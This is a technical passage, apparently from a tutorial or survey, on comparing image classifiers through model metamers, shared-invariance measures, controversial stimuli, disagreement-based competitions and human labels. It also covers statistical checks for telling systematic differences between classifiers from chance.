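The second stage of the comparison runs classifier B on pictures that are equivalent for classifier A, and it needs no search. Most research on this stage uses metamers. In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same to people, such as a pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green. A model metamer is a picture that differs from a reference picture but produces nearly the same representation in a given network. If a second network assigns the metamer and the reference picture to different classes, it is sensitive to a change that the first network ignores.

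### Making a metamer from noise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers in four steps:

1. Show the network a photograph and record A, the list of numbers that one of its stages (a layer or block of layers) computes.
2. Start a new picture from random noise and compute its list A′ at the same stage.
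3. Follow the gradient to change the pixels so that ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖ falls. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat step 3 for 24,000 small steps, halving the maximum step size every 3,000.

If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3.9), the ratio is 0.1 / 5 = 0.02. A match at one stage implies a match at all later stages, but earlier stages may differ.

The match is never exact. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the photograph and the two lists matched better, on three measures, than those of a million random pairs of training pictures.

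In the cat-and-dog example, suppose A's representation is shape alone. The photograph has shape 1 and texture 1, and the noise has shape 0.1 and texture −2. Texture has no effect on A's representation, so the gradient with respect to texture is zero. The search therefore raises shape to 1 and leaves texture at −2. As before, this changes B's answer but not A's. Features that A ignores keep the values they had in the noise, which helps explain why the metamers of many networks look like noise.

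In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi had earlier reconstructed pictures from representations, using a search that also rewarded smoothness to make the results look more natural. Feather and colleagues left out such rewards because they can hide what the network ignores. Rousselot and colleagues' diffusion samples are at the opposite extreme, because the diffusion model fills in everything the network ignores with realistic detail.

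### Recognition by people and by other networks

Feather and colleagues used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as "bear" and "chair". They made metamers from several stages of five standard networks, and later did the same for five networks trained on larger datasets. About 20 people took part in each experiment. On each trial, they saw a picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose its category from 16 icons. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so recognizing an easy version couldn't help them identify a harder one.

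For most networks, people recognized the metamers from early stages, which closely resemble the photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and ended close to the 6% expected from guessing, although each network still recognized its own metamers. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on Stylized ImageNet, which makes networks rely less on texture, didn't make the metamers easier for people to recognize, so a preference for texture can't be the whole explanation.

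Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to all the others. The 28 other networks generally failed to recognize the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50. When a network fails, the change from photograph to metamer has altered its answer but not ResNet50's. However, each change applies to only one photograph.

Other networks mostly recognized the same metamers that people did. The rank correlation between recognition by other networks and by people was at least 0.86, both across 219 stages of image networks and across 144 stages of networks that recognize spoken words. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network rather than required by the task. Depth probably explains much of the correlation, because nearly all people and networks recognize early-stage metamers and almost none recognize late-stage ones. The correlation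 would be stronger evidence if it also held among metamers from the same depth.

Adversarial training made late-stage metamers easier to recognize for people and for other networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some idiosyncratic invariances. If it had replaced them with new ones, the metamers would have been just as hard for other networks to recognize as before.

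Resistance to adversarial examples doesn't seem to be the cause, however. Across 26 image networks, it correlated with how well people recognized final-stage metamers (0.73), but mainly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were also about equally resistant, yet people recognized the metamers of one much better. That version blurs its internal signals slightly before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones.

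### A measure of shared invariance

Recognition is a coarse test, because a network may give a metamer the right class even though its representation has changed a lot. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compare representations instead. They take a set of pictures X and make a metamer of each one for a network m₁, which gives a second set X′. They then measure how similar the two sets are for another network, m₂:

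STIR(m₂ | m₁) = average over repetitions of CKA( m₂(X), m₂(X′) )

STIR stands for "similarity through inverted representations". The network after the bar is the one that the metamers come from, and the one before it is the network under test. CKA (centered kernel alignment) is a standard score for comparing two tables of representations, Y and Z, with one row per picture:

CKA(Y, Z) = ‖YᵀZ‖² / ( ‖YᵀY‖ ‖ZᵀZ‖ )

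The formula requires first subtracting each column's average from that column. The vertical bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if both tables arrange the pictures identically, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

Researchers more often use CKA to compare two networks' representations of the same photographs. Nanda and colleagues argue that this can't measure shared invariance, since nobody changes the photographs to see what happens. They tested the argument on small ResNet18 networks and CIFAR-10 pictures. The two networks in each of the first two pairs below differ only in their random starting weights, and the two figures are for the two directions:

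| Source of the metamers | Network under test | STIR | Same prediction by both networks on the metamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Another standard network | 0.61 and 0.56 | 52% and 35% |
| Adversarially trained | Another adversarially trained network | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89% and 90% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 0.51 | 56% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 0.41 | 14% |

The two standard networks were almost identical on ordinary photographs as measured by CKA (0.97). But on metamers made for one network, the other gave the same answer only about half the time or less, so different starting weights alone were enough to change what a standard network ignores.

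In standard networks, shared invariance was lower in later layers, while in adversarially trained networks it was similarly high in all layers. But adversarial training doesn't always lead to the same invariances. Nanda and colleagues compared networks trained with three versions of it that had similar accuracy and resistance to attacks, and found STIR values of only around 0.5 between most of the networks.

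Because STIR subtracts the column averages, it can miss a transformation that shifts B's representation by the same amount for every picture. Suppose B's representation consists of shape and texture, and every metamer made for A has the original's shape but a texture 3 lower. Subtracting the averages removes this shift, so STIR is 1, as if B were invariant. But lowering texture by 3 can still flip B's answer from "cat" to "dog", as before. Comparing the predictions, as in the last column of the table, helps detect distinguishing transformations that STIR misses.

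Nanda and colleagues also made metamers with a search that kept the first network's representation close to that of the original image while pushing the second network's away. Searches for other pictures that separate two models work in much the same way. STIR fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 for every pair, including the two adversarially trained networks that had scored above 0.9. Two networks with a high STIR therefore tend to ignore the same changes when the search isn't designed to separate them, but a change that does separate them may still be easy to find.

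### Why the direction matters

The two directions can give different values because one network may represent everything that another does and more. Suppose again that A represents only shape and B represents shape and texture. Two pictures with the same shape but different textures have the same representation in A and different representations in B. Two pictures with the same representation in B have the same shape and texture, so they also have the same representation in A. More generally, if A's representation is a function of B's, A(x) = g(B(x)), then B(x) = B(x′) implies A(x) = A(x′).

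STIR reflects this. Suppose four pictures cover every combination of shape 1 or −1 and texture 1 or −1, and the search for A's metamers leaves texture at 0 in all of them. The formula gives STIR(B | A) = 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71. B's metamers preserve both shape and texture, so STIR(A | B) = 1. Testing only B's metamers would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the two networks ignore the same things.

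This one-way relation holds for the representations but not for the scores. B's score stays the same when texture rises by as much as shape falls, but A's score changes. When only the class scores are matched, each classifier ignores something that the other reacts to. The result of a comparison therefore depends on the stage at which the pictures are matched.

A high value does not show that a network is a useful classifier. A network that copied its input would have no metamer except the photograph itself, which every other network would recognize. At the other extreme, a network that computed the same numbers for every picture would be invariant to every change, including those that other networks ignore. Neither network would be useful for classification. A one-way difference can show which network makes finer distinctions, but not whether those distinctions are relevant to the task.

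Nanda and colleagues tested three networks with different degrees of resistance to adversarial examples. Under attack, their accuracies were 51.5%, 34.6% and 0%, and on ordinary pictures they were 80.4%, 87.2% and 95.0%. In each pair, the more resistant network's metamers transferred better than the other's, with STIR values of 0.93 against 0.86, 0.51 against 0.41, and 0.52 against 0.34. Nanda and colleagues describe the more resistant network's invariances as "superior". (Their text swaps the labels for one of these comparisons, but the tables and the definition agree.)

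Adversarially trained networks react more to the standard network's metamers, even though their training is meant to make them less sensitive, because that training targets only small changes. In a standard network, a faint pattern can produce almost any representation, so the search can match the photograph's representation while leaving most of the noise in place. An adversarially trained network barely reacts to the faint pattern but does react to the noise. To match the photograph's representation in that network, the search has to make visible changes, which other networks are more likely to respond to as well.

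### Metamers for several networks at once

If some of what a network ignores is specific to that network, a picture that is a metamer for several networks should be easier for others to recognize, because the search can leave a feature at its noise value only if all the networks ignore it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search alternates between networks, taking 10 steps towards matching the first network's representation, 10 towards the second's, and so on, for 40,000 steps in total. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth and had about 25 other networks classify the results.

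Averaged across these networks, accuracy was 48% for the early layers, 55% for the middle ones and 42% for the late ones. In most previous experiments, accuracy for late layers was usually below 20%. The figure for early layers is surprisingly low, given that Feather and colleagues' early metamers closely resembled the originals. Leftover noise may explain this, in which case some of the errors come from an incomplete search rather than from shared invariances.

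Metamers made for four convolutional networks, or for three adversarially trained ones, remained recognizable at late layers, but those made for four standard vision transformers did not. With four transformers trained to resist attacks or image corruptions, the metamers looked natural, but other networks still recognized them poorly. Lukas and colleagues attribute this to the way transformers process pictures. But only eight of their 31 networks were transformers and most of the rest were convolutional, which gave convolutional metamers an advantage if networks with similar architectures ignore similar things. Lukas and colleagues also based their remarks about what looks natural to humans on inspection and automatic image-quality scores, without running an experiment with people.

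They also drew 100 random sets of 2 to 10 networks, mixing standard and adversarially trained ones, and matched only the middle layers. Other networks recognized 75% of these metamers on average. The sets that included an adversarially trained Swin transformer did best, scoring 12 percentage points higher than those without it.

Ensemble metamers are useful for comparing groups of classifiers because they vary only what every member of a group ignores. If a metamer made for four convolutional networks changed the answers of most transformers, that would be evidence of a difference between the groups, since a quirk of one convolutional network couldn't explain it. To see this difference, one would have to report accuracy separately for convolutional networks and transformers, rather than average it over a mixed collection of networks.

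### Fifteen families of networks

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, made such a comparison between groups, but used predictions of brain activity instead of classifiers' answers. They took 80 image classifiers from 15 architecture families, such as VGG, ResNet and ViT, and used the features inside each one to predict brain activity in scans of eight people looking at photographs. With two brain areas per person, this gave 80 × 8 × 2 = 1,280 prediction models.

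For 600 combinations of a person, a brain area and a photograph, they made one metamer per family, 9,000 in total. Each metamer started from noise and had to preserve the predictions of all the models in its family. They then measured how much each metamer changed the predictions of its own family and of every other family. A score of 0 means no change, and −1 means the squared change is as large as that between two unrelated photographs. The average score was −0.09 for a metamer's own family and −0.41 for other families.

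Let T_FG be the score of family F's metamers on family G's models, and T_GF the score in the other direction. Ono and colleagues split these scores into two parts:

symmetric part = (T_FG + T_GF) / 2

antisymmetric part = (T_FG − T_GF) / 2

The symmetric part is the average of the scores in the two directions, and the antisymmetric part is half the difference between them. If F's metamers score −0.3 on G and G's metamers score −0.5 on F, the symmetric part is −0.4 and the antisymmetric part is 0.1. Swapping F and G leaves the symmetric part unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part.

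Most of the pattern came from general tendencies of each family rather than relations between particular pairs. Ono and colleagues gave each family two numbers, one for its overall level of transfer and one for its role. The role is positive if the family's metamers preserve other families' predictions better than other families' metamers preserve its own. The levels accounted for 83% of the variation in the symmetric part, and the roles for 91% of the squared size of the antisymmetric part. Ranking the 15 families by role would therefore predict fairly well which direction of transfer works better between any two of them.

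For example, in one person's data for one brain area, VGG and MobileNet had almost equal levels, but their roles were 0.091 and −0.082, respectively. Given these numbers, VGG's metamers should score about 0.35 higher on MobileNet than MobileNet's metamers do on VGG (2 × (0.091 + 0.082)). VGG resembles B and MobileNet resembles A, in that VGG reacts to changes that leave MobileNet's predictions almost the same.

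The pattern was stable, as scores from one half of the photographs closely matched those from the other half, with a reliability of 0.98. When predicting scores for new photographs, the family-wide numbers reduced the squared error by about 30%, and relations specific to particular pairs reduced it by only another 6%.

Ono and colleagues caution that the roles may partly reflect how they made the metamers. The families contain between 1 and 15 networks, so some metamers had to satisfy many more conditions than others. The ensemble results suggest that metamers made for more networks transfer better. This could explain why VGG's metamers transfer well, since VGG has eight networks and MobileNet has three. It doesn't as easily explain why VGG's predictions change strongly in response to other families' metamers.

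It is also uncertain how much of this applies to the original classifiers, because the experiment did not use their last layers, which produce the class scores. The features themselves do seem to matter, because the pattern of transfer was at least as consistent between people when Ono and colleagues compared compressed features directly, without the fitted predictions of brain activity.

### What noise-like metamers say about photographs

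All these searches start from noise, and many of the resulting pictures still look like noise. Two networks may disagree about such pictures, as they may about static, and still use the same features in every photograph. Feather and colleagues find it unsurprising that systems with similar answers on natural pictures respond differently to other pictures. Ono and colleagues list as a limitation that nobody has tested whether their findings hold for more natural metamers.

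Feather and colleagues found no relation between how recognizable a network's metamers are and how well it does on two common tests that use pictures such as blurred photographs, silhouettes and line drawings (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17). This suggests that metamers don't simply measure how badly a network copes with unusual pictures. Changes in training and architecture did make metamers more recognizable, so their noisy appearance isn't an inevitable result of the search.

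They also tested whether a preference for smooth pictures would solve the problem. Adding this preference to the search made a standard AlexNet's metamers easier for people to recognize, but adversarial training without it helped more. The smoother metamers also tended to match the network's representation less closely. This shows that smoothness isn't enough, but it doesn't test whether realism would be, because a smooth picture is still far from a realistic one.

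The search method can change the conclusion as well as how the images look. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) reports that image pairs generated with different loss functions can lead to "very different conclusions" about whether a network and people ignore the same changes.

Tausani and colleagues found a similar dependence with Stretch-and-Squeeze, which searches with an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. They had 25 people and several other networks classify pictures that a ResNet50 had treated as nearly equivalent to a reference. When the search maximized the difference in pixels, the adversarially trained ResNet50's pictures were easier to recognize than the standard one's, which matches the results from noise. This advantage shrank when the search maximized the difference in deeper layers, because the adversarially trained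 network's pictures became harder to recognize and the standard network's became easier. One network's invariances may therefore be more widely shared than another's for changes in brightness but not for changes in pose.

A noise-like metamer is best treated as proof that some change separates two classifiers. In the cat-and-dog example, the metamer with shape 1 and texture −2 proves that A ignores texture and B doesn't. This difference has no effect on photographs in which fur always matches outline, but it matters a great deal for photographs of cats in dog costumes. Finding out which case applies requires varying the ignored feature within the range found in photographs and running both classifiers on the results. With real networks, one must first know what the feature is, which noise-like metamers rarely reveal. Running the second classifier on realistic samples, such as those from Rousselot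 and colleagues' diffusion method, would be a more direct test.

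## When two classifiers disagree, which one is right?

If a picture has exactly one correct class and two classifiers name different ones, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Knowing which classifier changed its answer doesn't settle the matter either, because the transformation may have changed what the picture shows. Suppose that both classifiers correctly call a picture "cat". After a transformation, A still answers "cat" and B answers "dog":

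| What the changed picture shows | A ("cat") | B ("dog") |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | Right | Wrong |
| A dog | Wrong | Right |
| A rabbit | Wrong | Wrong |
| A cat and a dog | Right | Right |
| Nothing recognizable | No correct answer | No correct answer |

If the transformation turns the pictured object into a dog, the classifier whose output stayed the same has missed the change. In DiG-IN's search, for example, CLIP accepted waffles as a waffle iron.

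### Errors of invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program designed to produce errors of this kind. For each of 100 digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the program found the most similar training picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of the difference into the original. Changing about 25 pixels this way can turn an 8 into a 3. The program used no classifier. People then labelled the results, and for 55 of the 100 pictures, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

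On the pictures that people read as a new digit, a standard network matched the human label 80% of the time. Five classifiers designed to resist adversarial examples matched it only 27% to 58% of the time. Their designers had made them ignore small changes, including some that change which digit people see.

Another classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, its answer would match the original label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers redrew 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of them. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even when the changes made people see a different digit.

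People have to label the edited digits, because a program that edits a digit can't determine whether the edit succeeded. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that an algorithm from earlier work did not label the images correctly, and uses human labels instead.

### How to make a controversial stimulus

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, let two classifiers determine the pictures and asked people only afterwards. To make a controversial stimulus, their search changes a picture until the two models confidently put it in different classes, instead of holding one model's output fixed as Wang and Simoncelli did. If model A should see a 7 and model B a 3, the score of a picture is

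min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is A's probability that the picture contains a 7. Golan and colleagues gave every class its own probability, and these need not add up to 1, because a person may also see two digits in a picture or none.

Suppose A assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "7" and 0.05 to "3", while B assigns 0.80 to "3" and 0.10 to "7". The four values are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, and the score is the smallest, 0.80. This is above the 0.75 threshold for a sufficiently controversial picture. If B assigned 0.60 to "7" instead, the last value and the score would both fall to 0.40, because B would then partly share A's answer.

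The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels along the gradient of a smooth approximation to this minimum. Over three rounds, the approximation gets closer to the true minimum, so the search focuses increasingly on whichever of the four conditions is furthest from being met. If the final score is below 0.85, the search restarts from new noise, up to five times. Because the search starts from noise, any recognizable digit must come from the models, not the starting picture. The search can fail, for instance if both models assign exactly the same pictures to the two classes.

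### The results for digits and small photographs

The first experiment compared nine MNIST models. Most were discriminative, meaning that they learn only to map pictures to labels. Two were generative, meaning that they learn what pictures of each digit look like and choose the digit that best explains the picture. Golan and colleagues selected 20 controversial stimuli for each of the 36 pairs of models, 720 in total, and added 100 ordinary test digits. Thirty people rated how likely each picture was to contain each of the ten digits, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The table gives the average correlation between a model's probabilities and a person's ratings:

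| MNIST model | Test error | All pictures | Synthetic pictures | Ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), generative, one VAE per digit | 1.00% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Capsule network that redraws the picture as each digit and compares | 0.29% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian KDE, generative, compares pixels with training pictures | 3.21% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on the total change | 1.07% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
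| Small VGG, also trained on non-digits | 0.59% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.42% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Capsule network | 0.24% | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on the change per pixel | 1.47% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Small VGG | 0.47% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Accuracy would have been a poor guide to which model people would agree with on the synthetic pictures. The plain capsule network was the most accurate model but ranked seventh, and the Gaussian KDE ranked third with an error rate 13 times as high. The two generative models did worst on ordinary digits.

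ABS came closest to people's judgments on images generated from noise, but it did worse than the standard network on Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits. It agreed with people on 58% of the digits with few changed pixels, compared with 80% for the standard network. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4, it agreed with people on 18%, compared with 51% for the standard network.

The second experiment used seven models for CIFAR-10. It had 420 synthetic pictures, again 20 per pair, and 60 ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues ran it twice, with new pictures and 30 new people each time, and got almost identical results:

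| CIFAR-10 model | Test error | All pictures | Synthetic pictures | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Energy Model (JEM), partly generative | 9.7% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on the change per pixel | 13.0% | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Adversarially trained, limit on the total change | 18.4% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| VGG-16, pre-trained on ImageNet | 4.4% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
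| Predictive coding network | 6.7% | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Wide-ResNet | 6.2% | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian KDE | 61.2% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The comparison between JEM and Wide-ResNet is the most informative, because they have the same architecture. JEM is also trained to learn which pictures are realistic, and its correlation with people's ratings on synthetic pictures was more than twice Wide-ResNet's. Training may not be the only reason, since JEM also makes its input slightly more realistic before classifying it. Golan and colleagues suggest that human vision may also be partly generative. But in both experiments, the average of the other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did.

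### When people side with neither classifier

Most controversial stimuli for two standard discriminative networks looked meaningless to people, which counts against both networks. The small VGG trained with non-digits, such as letters and scrambled pictures, still detected digits where people saw none.

It is hard to say how often this happened in the CIFAR-10 experiment, because the instructions encouraged people to find something even in noise. In pilot runs, some people had rated all unnatural pictures zero for every class, so Golan and colleagues told participants that every picture contained hints of at least one class and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognize.

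Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made more recognizable pictures by searching the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Each picture made two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagree, using eight classes such as "lion" and "race car". Ten people saw each of the 1,008 pictures and chose between the two classifiers' answers. Their choices matched each classifier's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people at least 85% of the time.

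The four classifiers' percentages had to average about 50%, because every choice against one classifier counted for its opponent. The experiment could still show whether any classifier stood out, and none did. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that shared people's preferences reached about 86%. The real classifiers stayed near 50% even on pictures where all ten people agreed. Most pictures therefore had a clear winner, but no classifier consistently beat another. People could not answer that a picture showed neither class, so the experiment doesn't show how often both classifiers were wrong.

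Using a third classifier as the judge would be cheaper than using a group of people. Reznik and colleagues ran 17 other adversarially trained classifiers on the same pictures, and on average they agreed with a person 67% of the time. Two people agreed 81% of the time. A third classifier is therefore a better judge than a coin toss but a worse one than a single person. Picking a more accurate or more attack-resistant classifier would probably not help, since neither property correlated significantly with agreement.

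### A competition on ordinary photographs

*I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) searched existing photographs for disagreements between classifiers instead of synthesizing pictures. Its maximum discrepancy competition compared 11 ImageNet classifiers on 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, it selected the 30 photographs on which the two predicted classes were furthest apart. Both classifiers had to have a confidence of at least 0.8, and no more than three photographs could share a predicted class. People therefore had to label only 1,650 photographs, and a larger collection would not have increased that number.

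The distance between two classes is the length of the shortest path between them in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. Each link is half as long as a link one level higher. If the top links have length 1, two classes that meet at the top after two links each are 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3 apart. Two classes that meet four levels lower, also after two links each, are 3/16, or about 0.19, apart. The competition therefore ranks a photograph that one classifier labels an animal and the other a vehicle above one that they label as different breeds of dog.

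Five graduate students with expertise in computer vision judged photographs found by searching for the largest disagreements between two classifiers. They answered whether each photograph contained the first classifier's class and whether it contained the second's, and the majority answer decided each question. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the photographs, both on 32.9%, and neither on 13.6%. Two classifiers can disagree strongly and both be right when a photograph shows several objects, such as guacamole in a mortar.

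For each pair of classifiers, Wang and colleagues divided one classifier's accuracy on the pair's 30 photographs by the other's. If the first is right on 18 and the second on 12, the ratio is 1.5, and its inverse is 0.67. They then ranked the classifiers using the principal eigenvector of the matrix of all these ratios, which gives more weight to doing well against a strong classifier. With only these two classifiers, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.4.

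The ranking mostly followed ordinary ImageNet accuracy (the published ranks give a rank correlation of 0.87, the text 0.89), but PNASNet-5-Large was third in accuracy and seventh in the competition. VGG16BN and ResNet34 also had almost identical accuracies, 73.36% and 73.31%, but VGG16BN came ninth and ResNet34 last, with ResNet101 between them.

The photographs also suggested that some classifiers were wrongly confident they saw a snorkel because the scene was under water, or a toaster because there was toast. One could use these cues as transformations, for example by adding toast to pictures of kitchens and measuring which classifiers' confidence in "toaster" rises.

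Wang and colleagues state four limits. The competition compares classifiers with each other and doesn't measure absolute performance. It assumes they are all reasonably good, since bad classifiers' errors are less meaningful. WordNet distances don't fully match people's sense of how different two classes are. The confidence values used for the selection don't have a firm basis. This last problem could affect which classifiers look bad, because an overconfident classifier's errors can pass the 0.8 confidence filter when a more cautious classifier's would be excluded.

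### Pictures on which people differ

Asking people which classifier is right settles the disagreement only if the people agree with each other. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate digits that people might disagree about. For each digit, either one classifier gave two answers similar probabilities, or two classifiers gave different answers with high confidence. After excluding careless participants, the study had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 pictures.

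People disagreed about more than half of the pictures. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as a success if at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits and each digit got at least 10%. This is a low bar because, with about six answers per picture, one answer for the less common digit meets the 10% minimum, and that person may have pressed the wrong key. The success rate was above 35% for 1 and 7 and for 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8.

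Wei and colleagues found better evidence of real differences between people by adjusting models to individuals. Training on everyone's answers raised prediction accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and further training on one person's answers added about 5. The individual training helped for 241 of the 246 people, which would be unlikely if their differences were only slips. In a second experiment, the researchers used such models to generate digits that particular pairs of people should label differently. The share of pictures that a pair labeled differently was only 3 points higher than with the earlier pictures. But when the two people did disagree, they gave the intended answers, rather than each other's, 12 points more often.

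If people really do differ about a picture, two classifiers that disagree about it may both be giving reasonable answers. One can then compare their confidences with the distribution of people's answers. Suppose 60% of people read a digit as 3 and 40% as 5:

| Classifier | Confidence in "3" | Confidence in "5" | Average loss over people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
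| R | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Q favours the less popular digit, while R favours the more popular one. R is far too confident, so its loss is much higher than Q's. Comparing only their top answers would have ranked R above Q.

The distribution depends on who labels the image. Wei and colleagues name culture as an influence that their data can't fully capture. For instance, some people learn to write a 1 with a long upstroke, and others might read that as a 7.

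### When people are the wrong judges

Golan and colleagues wanted to find the best model of human vision, so people's answers were the standard by definition. For someone who wants to use a classifier, people's answers are only a proxy for the truth. They are a good proxy for pictures of cats and trucks, but a layperson's reading of a medical scan is unreliable, and even an expert's may be less reliable than a tissue sample. If two classifiers disagree about a scan, the one that matches the doctor's reading could still be wrong.

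A model can also be accurate on everyday tasks without being similar to people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya, 2026) compared 45 vision models with data from earlier studies of human perception, on tasks such as recognizing silhouettes and finding the odd one out. Several closed models, whose weights aren't public, matched people substantially less well than their benchmark accuracy would suggest.

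Some transformed images don't need new labels because the original label still applies. A photograph of a bear still shows a bear with a half-transparent cobweb laid over it, so the ModelDiff networks that became more confident in "spider" shifted in the wrong direction. This holds only if the transformation leaves the labelled object recognizable and adds no other object that deserves a label.

Even a correct label can only show whether a classifier's answer is right, not which features it used. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On ordinary test pictures, this network could be more accurate than one that uses the animals' appearance. Photographing the same dog with both kinds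 of camera would reveal the problem, because the correct answer stays the same and only the network that relies on camera traces should change its answer.

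## How can one tell a systematic difference from an accident?

A test such as photographing the same dog with two kinds of camera is worth doing only if the two classifiers differ consistently. A search for disagreement will usually find some, even between two networks from the same training recipe. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm et al., 2025) cites a result that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many pictures as each gets wrong, provided that the training runs as a group are well calibrated. Two networks with 95% accuracy would then disagree on about 500 of 10,000 test pictures. Someone who looks through those 500 can probably find ten that contain a yellow object, and may conclude that one network relies more on yellow even if the pattern is an accident.

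Trying many transformations and keeping the best one can make an accident look like a systematic difference. Suppose someone tries 100 transformations that have no real effect on average, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest measured effect will typically be about 0.025. If they measure that transformation again on new pictures, its measured effect will be zero on average.

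### What each check rules out

| Check | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measure on images that played no part in the search | A chance pattern in the searched images | New images from the same dataset share its peculiarities |
| Train each algorithm several times | A quirk of one training run | The recipes may differ in more than the intended setting |
| Apply a control change of the same size, such as a blue patch instead of a yellow one | An effect that any patch would have | The two patches may differ in more than colour |
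| Vary the intensity | An effect that depends on one lucky setting | A strong version may cover the object |
| Run a third classifier | A peculiarity of one of the two | Classifiers trained on the same images may share it |
| Look for the effect in real photographs | Traces of an image generator or of editing | Photographs with the feature may differ in other ways too |
| Count every hypothesis tried | One lucky success among many failures | People forget informal attempts |

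Few studies do all of this. Shah and colleagues averaged over 500 models per algorithm and used several intensities, but they measured the effects on the same test images that ModelDiff had drawn its groups from. This probably matters little for the spider web overlay. If the 17 classes are equally common, only 200 of the 3,400 test images in Living17 show spiders, so the overlay was new to nearly all the images. Augustin and colleagues used real photographs to confirm several of the errors found with DiG-IN, but only for one pair of trained networks at a time.

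In Waterbirds, a blue control patch may look like water and lower the confidence in "land bird", which would make the yellow patch's effect seem more distinctive than it is. Control patches in several colours would be safer than one.

The number of hypotheses tested matters because a conventional significance test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which for 20 tests raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to about 3. Only tests on the new images count, so someone who tries 100 ideas on one set of images and then tests a single idea on another set needs no correction.

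### Errors from images and from training runs

Suppose that a transformation raises the confidence in "land bird" by 0.08 on average across 1,000 new images, and that the change varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is the typical distance between this average and the one we would get from an unlimited supply of similar images:

0.30 / √1,000 = 0.0095

This figure describes one trained network. For a claim about the algorithm, we have to train it again and see how much the average changes. If ten runs give ten average effects with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error from runs is

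0.05 / √10 = 0.016

The two errors combine to √(0.0095² + 0.016²), or about 0.018, so an effect of 0.08 is still more than four standard errors from zero. In this example, extra training runs reduce the error more than extra images do:

| Images | Runs | Error from images | Error from runs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0095 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0030 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
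| 1,000 | 40 | 0.0095 | 0.0079 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.0095 | 0.0022 | 0.0097 |

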